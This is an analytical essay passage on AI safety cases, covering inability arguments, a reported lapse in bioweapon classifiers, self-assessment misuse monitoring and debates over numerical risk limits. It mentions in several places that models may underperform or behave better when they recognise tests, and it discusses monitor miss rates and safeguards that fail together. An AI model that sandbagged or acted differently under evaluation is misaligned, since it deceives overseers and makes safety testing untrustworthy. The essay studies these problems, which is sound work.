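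The simplest argument is that the model is unable to cause the harm. If it can't help with a cyberattack even when experts try hard to make it, the developer doesn't need to show that it would refuse. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have published a template for this argument. It doesn't depend on how users behave, but it fails if the testers elicit less than the model can do, for instance because the model underperforms when it detects that it is being tested. It also stops applying once a model gains the capability. Anthropic says that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so the company can no longer use an inability argument for that risk.

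The developer then has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and that argument must cover much more than a classifier. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a risk assessment that Anthropic published in August. For eleven months, the company's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models to produce training feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could have noticed the problem from the records.

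Anthropic later had another model search the contractors' and staff members' messages, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate red-teaming. This suggests there was little misuse that the searching model could recognise. The miss rate on that channel matters most for the safety argument, and it was 100% regardless of how the classifiers had performed in tests.

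Monitoring can catch some of what the other safeguards miss. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for signs of misuse immediately after responding. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

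These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, and the true miss rate could be quite different. Suppose the stronger classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and is always right when it flags one. Self-assessment then catches the 62% of harmful conversations that both flag, plus an unknown share of the 20% that the stronger classifier misses, so its miss rate could be anywhere from 18% to 38%. At a billion conversations a day, a 1% false-positive rate would produce ten million false flags daily, so the assessment includes a priority score to help reviewers choose which flags to check.

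The safeguards may fail together, since a prompt that gets a model to help may also cause it to classify the conversation as harmless. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so the methods don't all miss the same cases. But that finding doesn't show how often all the safeguards fail together. Until that rate is known, developers can limit the damage through staged deployment, as on the grid.

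### The critique from assurance researchers

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main objection is that published safety cases for AI mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing seriously wrong with it. In aviation, an engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are one step among many.

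This objection is consistent with the statistics. If a model may recognise tests, an error-free result is weak evidence, and a larger test doesn't make it stronger. The case for accepting the model therefore has to rest partly on how developers made it. For example, they could record which dangerous material they removed from the training data, or whether training rewarded deception.

Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments in safety cases. One published case cites test results to support the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but doesn't explain why those results justify the claim. Feakins and colleagues worry about "paper safety", in which a company produces a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should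 concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

Their alternative is to list hazardous events and require controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. It is more complete, but it doesn't remove the measurement problem. As an example of risk reduction, they cite the drop in covert actions that Schoen and colleagues reported, and suggest that the developer might accept what remains as residual risk. If models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests, the developer would be accepting a risk that exceeds the measured 0.4% by an unknown amount.

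Outside reviewers could make paper safety less likely, but they need access to the systems they review. ITPro reports that Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, the first time the company had left the institute out. The reasons haven't been confirmed, and Anthropic did give similar US organisations access.

### Should frontier AI have numerical risk limits?

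A safety case must show that a system is safe enough, and people disagree about whether to define "enough" numerically. For the grid classifier, a limit of one unforeseen instability in 10,000 years determined the tolerable miss rate and the size of the test. A comparable limit for AI might be a maximum yearly probability that a model contributes to a thousand deaths.

The best reason to put a number on risk is that nobody can check a decision without one. Constantin reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026. An outsider can't tell whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold, or how much further it could rise before the company would stop. Developers who rely on capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain things, have also decided how much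 risk to accept, but they haven't stated it.

Opponents reply that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Estimating the risk of a biological attack means multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that the model's help makes the difference, and the number of victims. If each factor could be wrong by a factor of five in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 625. An estimate of one in 100,000 a year could then mean anything from about one in 160 to one in 60 million. If the limit fell in the middle of that range, the result would depend on the assessor's choice of assumptions, even though it would look like a measurement.

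Supporters answer that the limit should be compared with the upper end of the range, as in ordinary testing. Uncertainty then counts against the developer, who has a reason to reduce it. But the upper end of an expert's range is the expert's own judgment, whereas an upper confidence bound is calculated from data. A company could choose experts who give narrow ranges, and there is no record of past disasters to show which experts are well calibrated. An honest range may also be so wide that no highly capable model could pass. Some supporters would accept that outcome, but it would also rule out models that may speed up medical research.

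Lee and colleagues describe arguments that a new system is no worse than an existing one, which seem to avoid the need for a numerical acceptance criterion. But the existing system may never have had a safety assessment, and small increases in risk accumulate if each model is compared only with the last. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10%, too little to detect, would together multiply it by 2.6.

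Feakins and colleagues favour the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must keep reducing a risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This suits a changing technology better than a rigid standard, but judging the benefit requires estimating the probability of harm. If a disaster would cost a trillion euros, halving its yearly probability is worth 50 million euros a year when that probability is one in 10,000, but 50,000 euros a year when it is one in ten million. British practice also sets numerical limits. The Health and Safety Executive's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as normally unacceptable.

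In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a compromise in which companies would state a numerical risk limit, use it to help decide which capabilities require which safeguards, and then base individual release decisions mainly on those capabilities, which they can test more reliably. The risk estimate would be just as uncertain, but experts could debate it publicly before a particular release depended on it. Koessler and colleagues add that regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit. That seems right, because many people who would bear the risk have never used the product.
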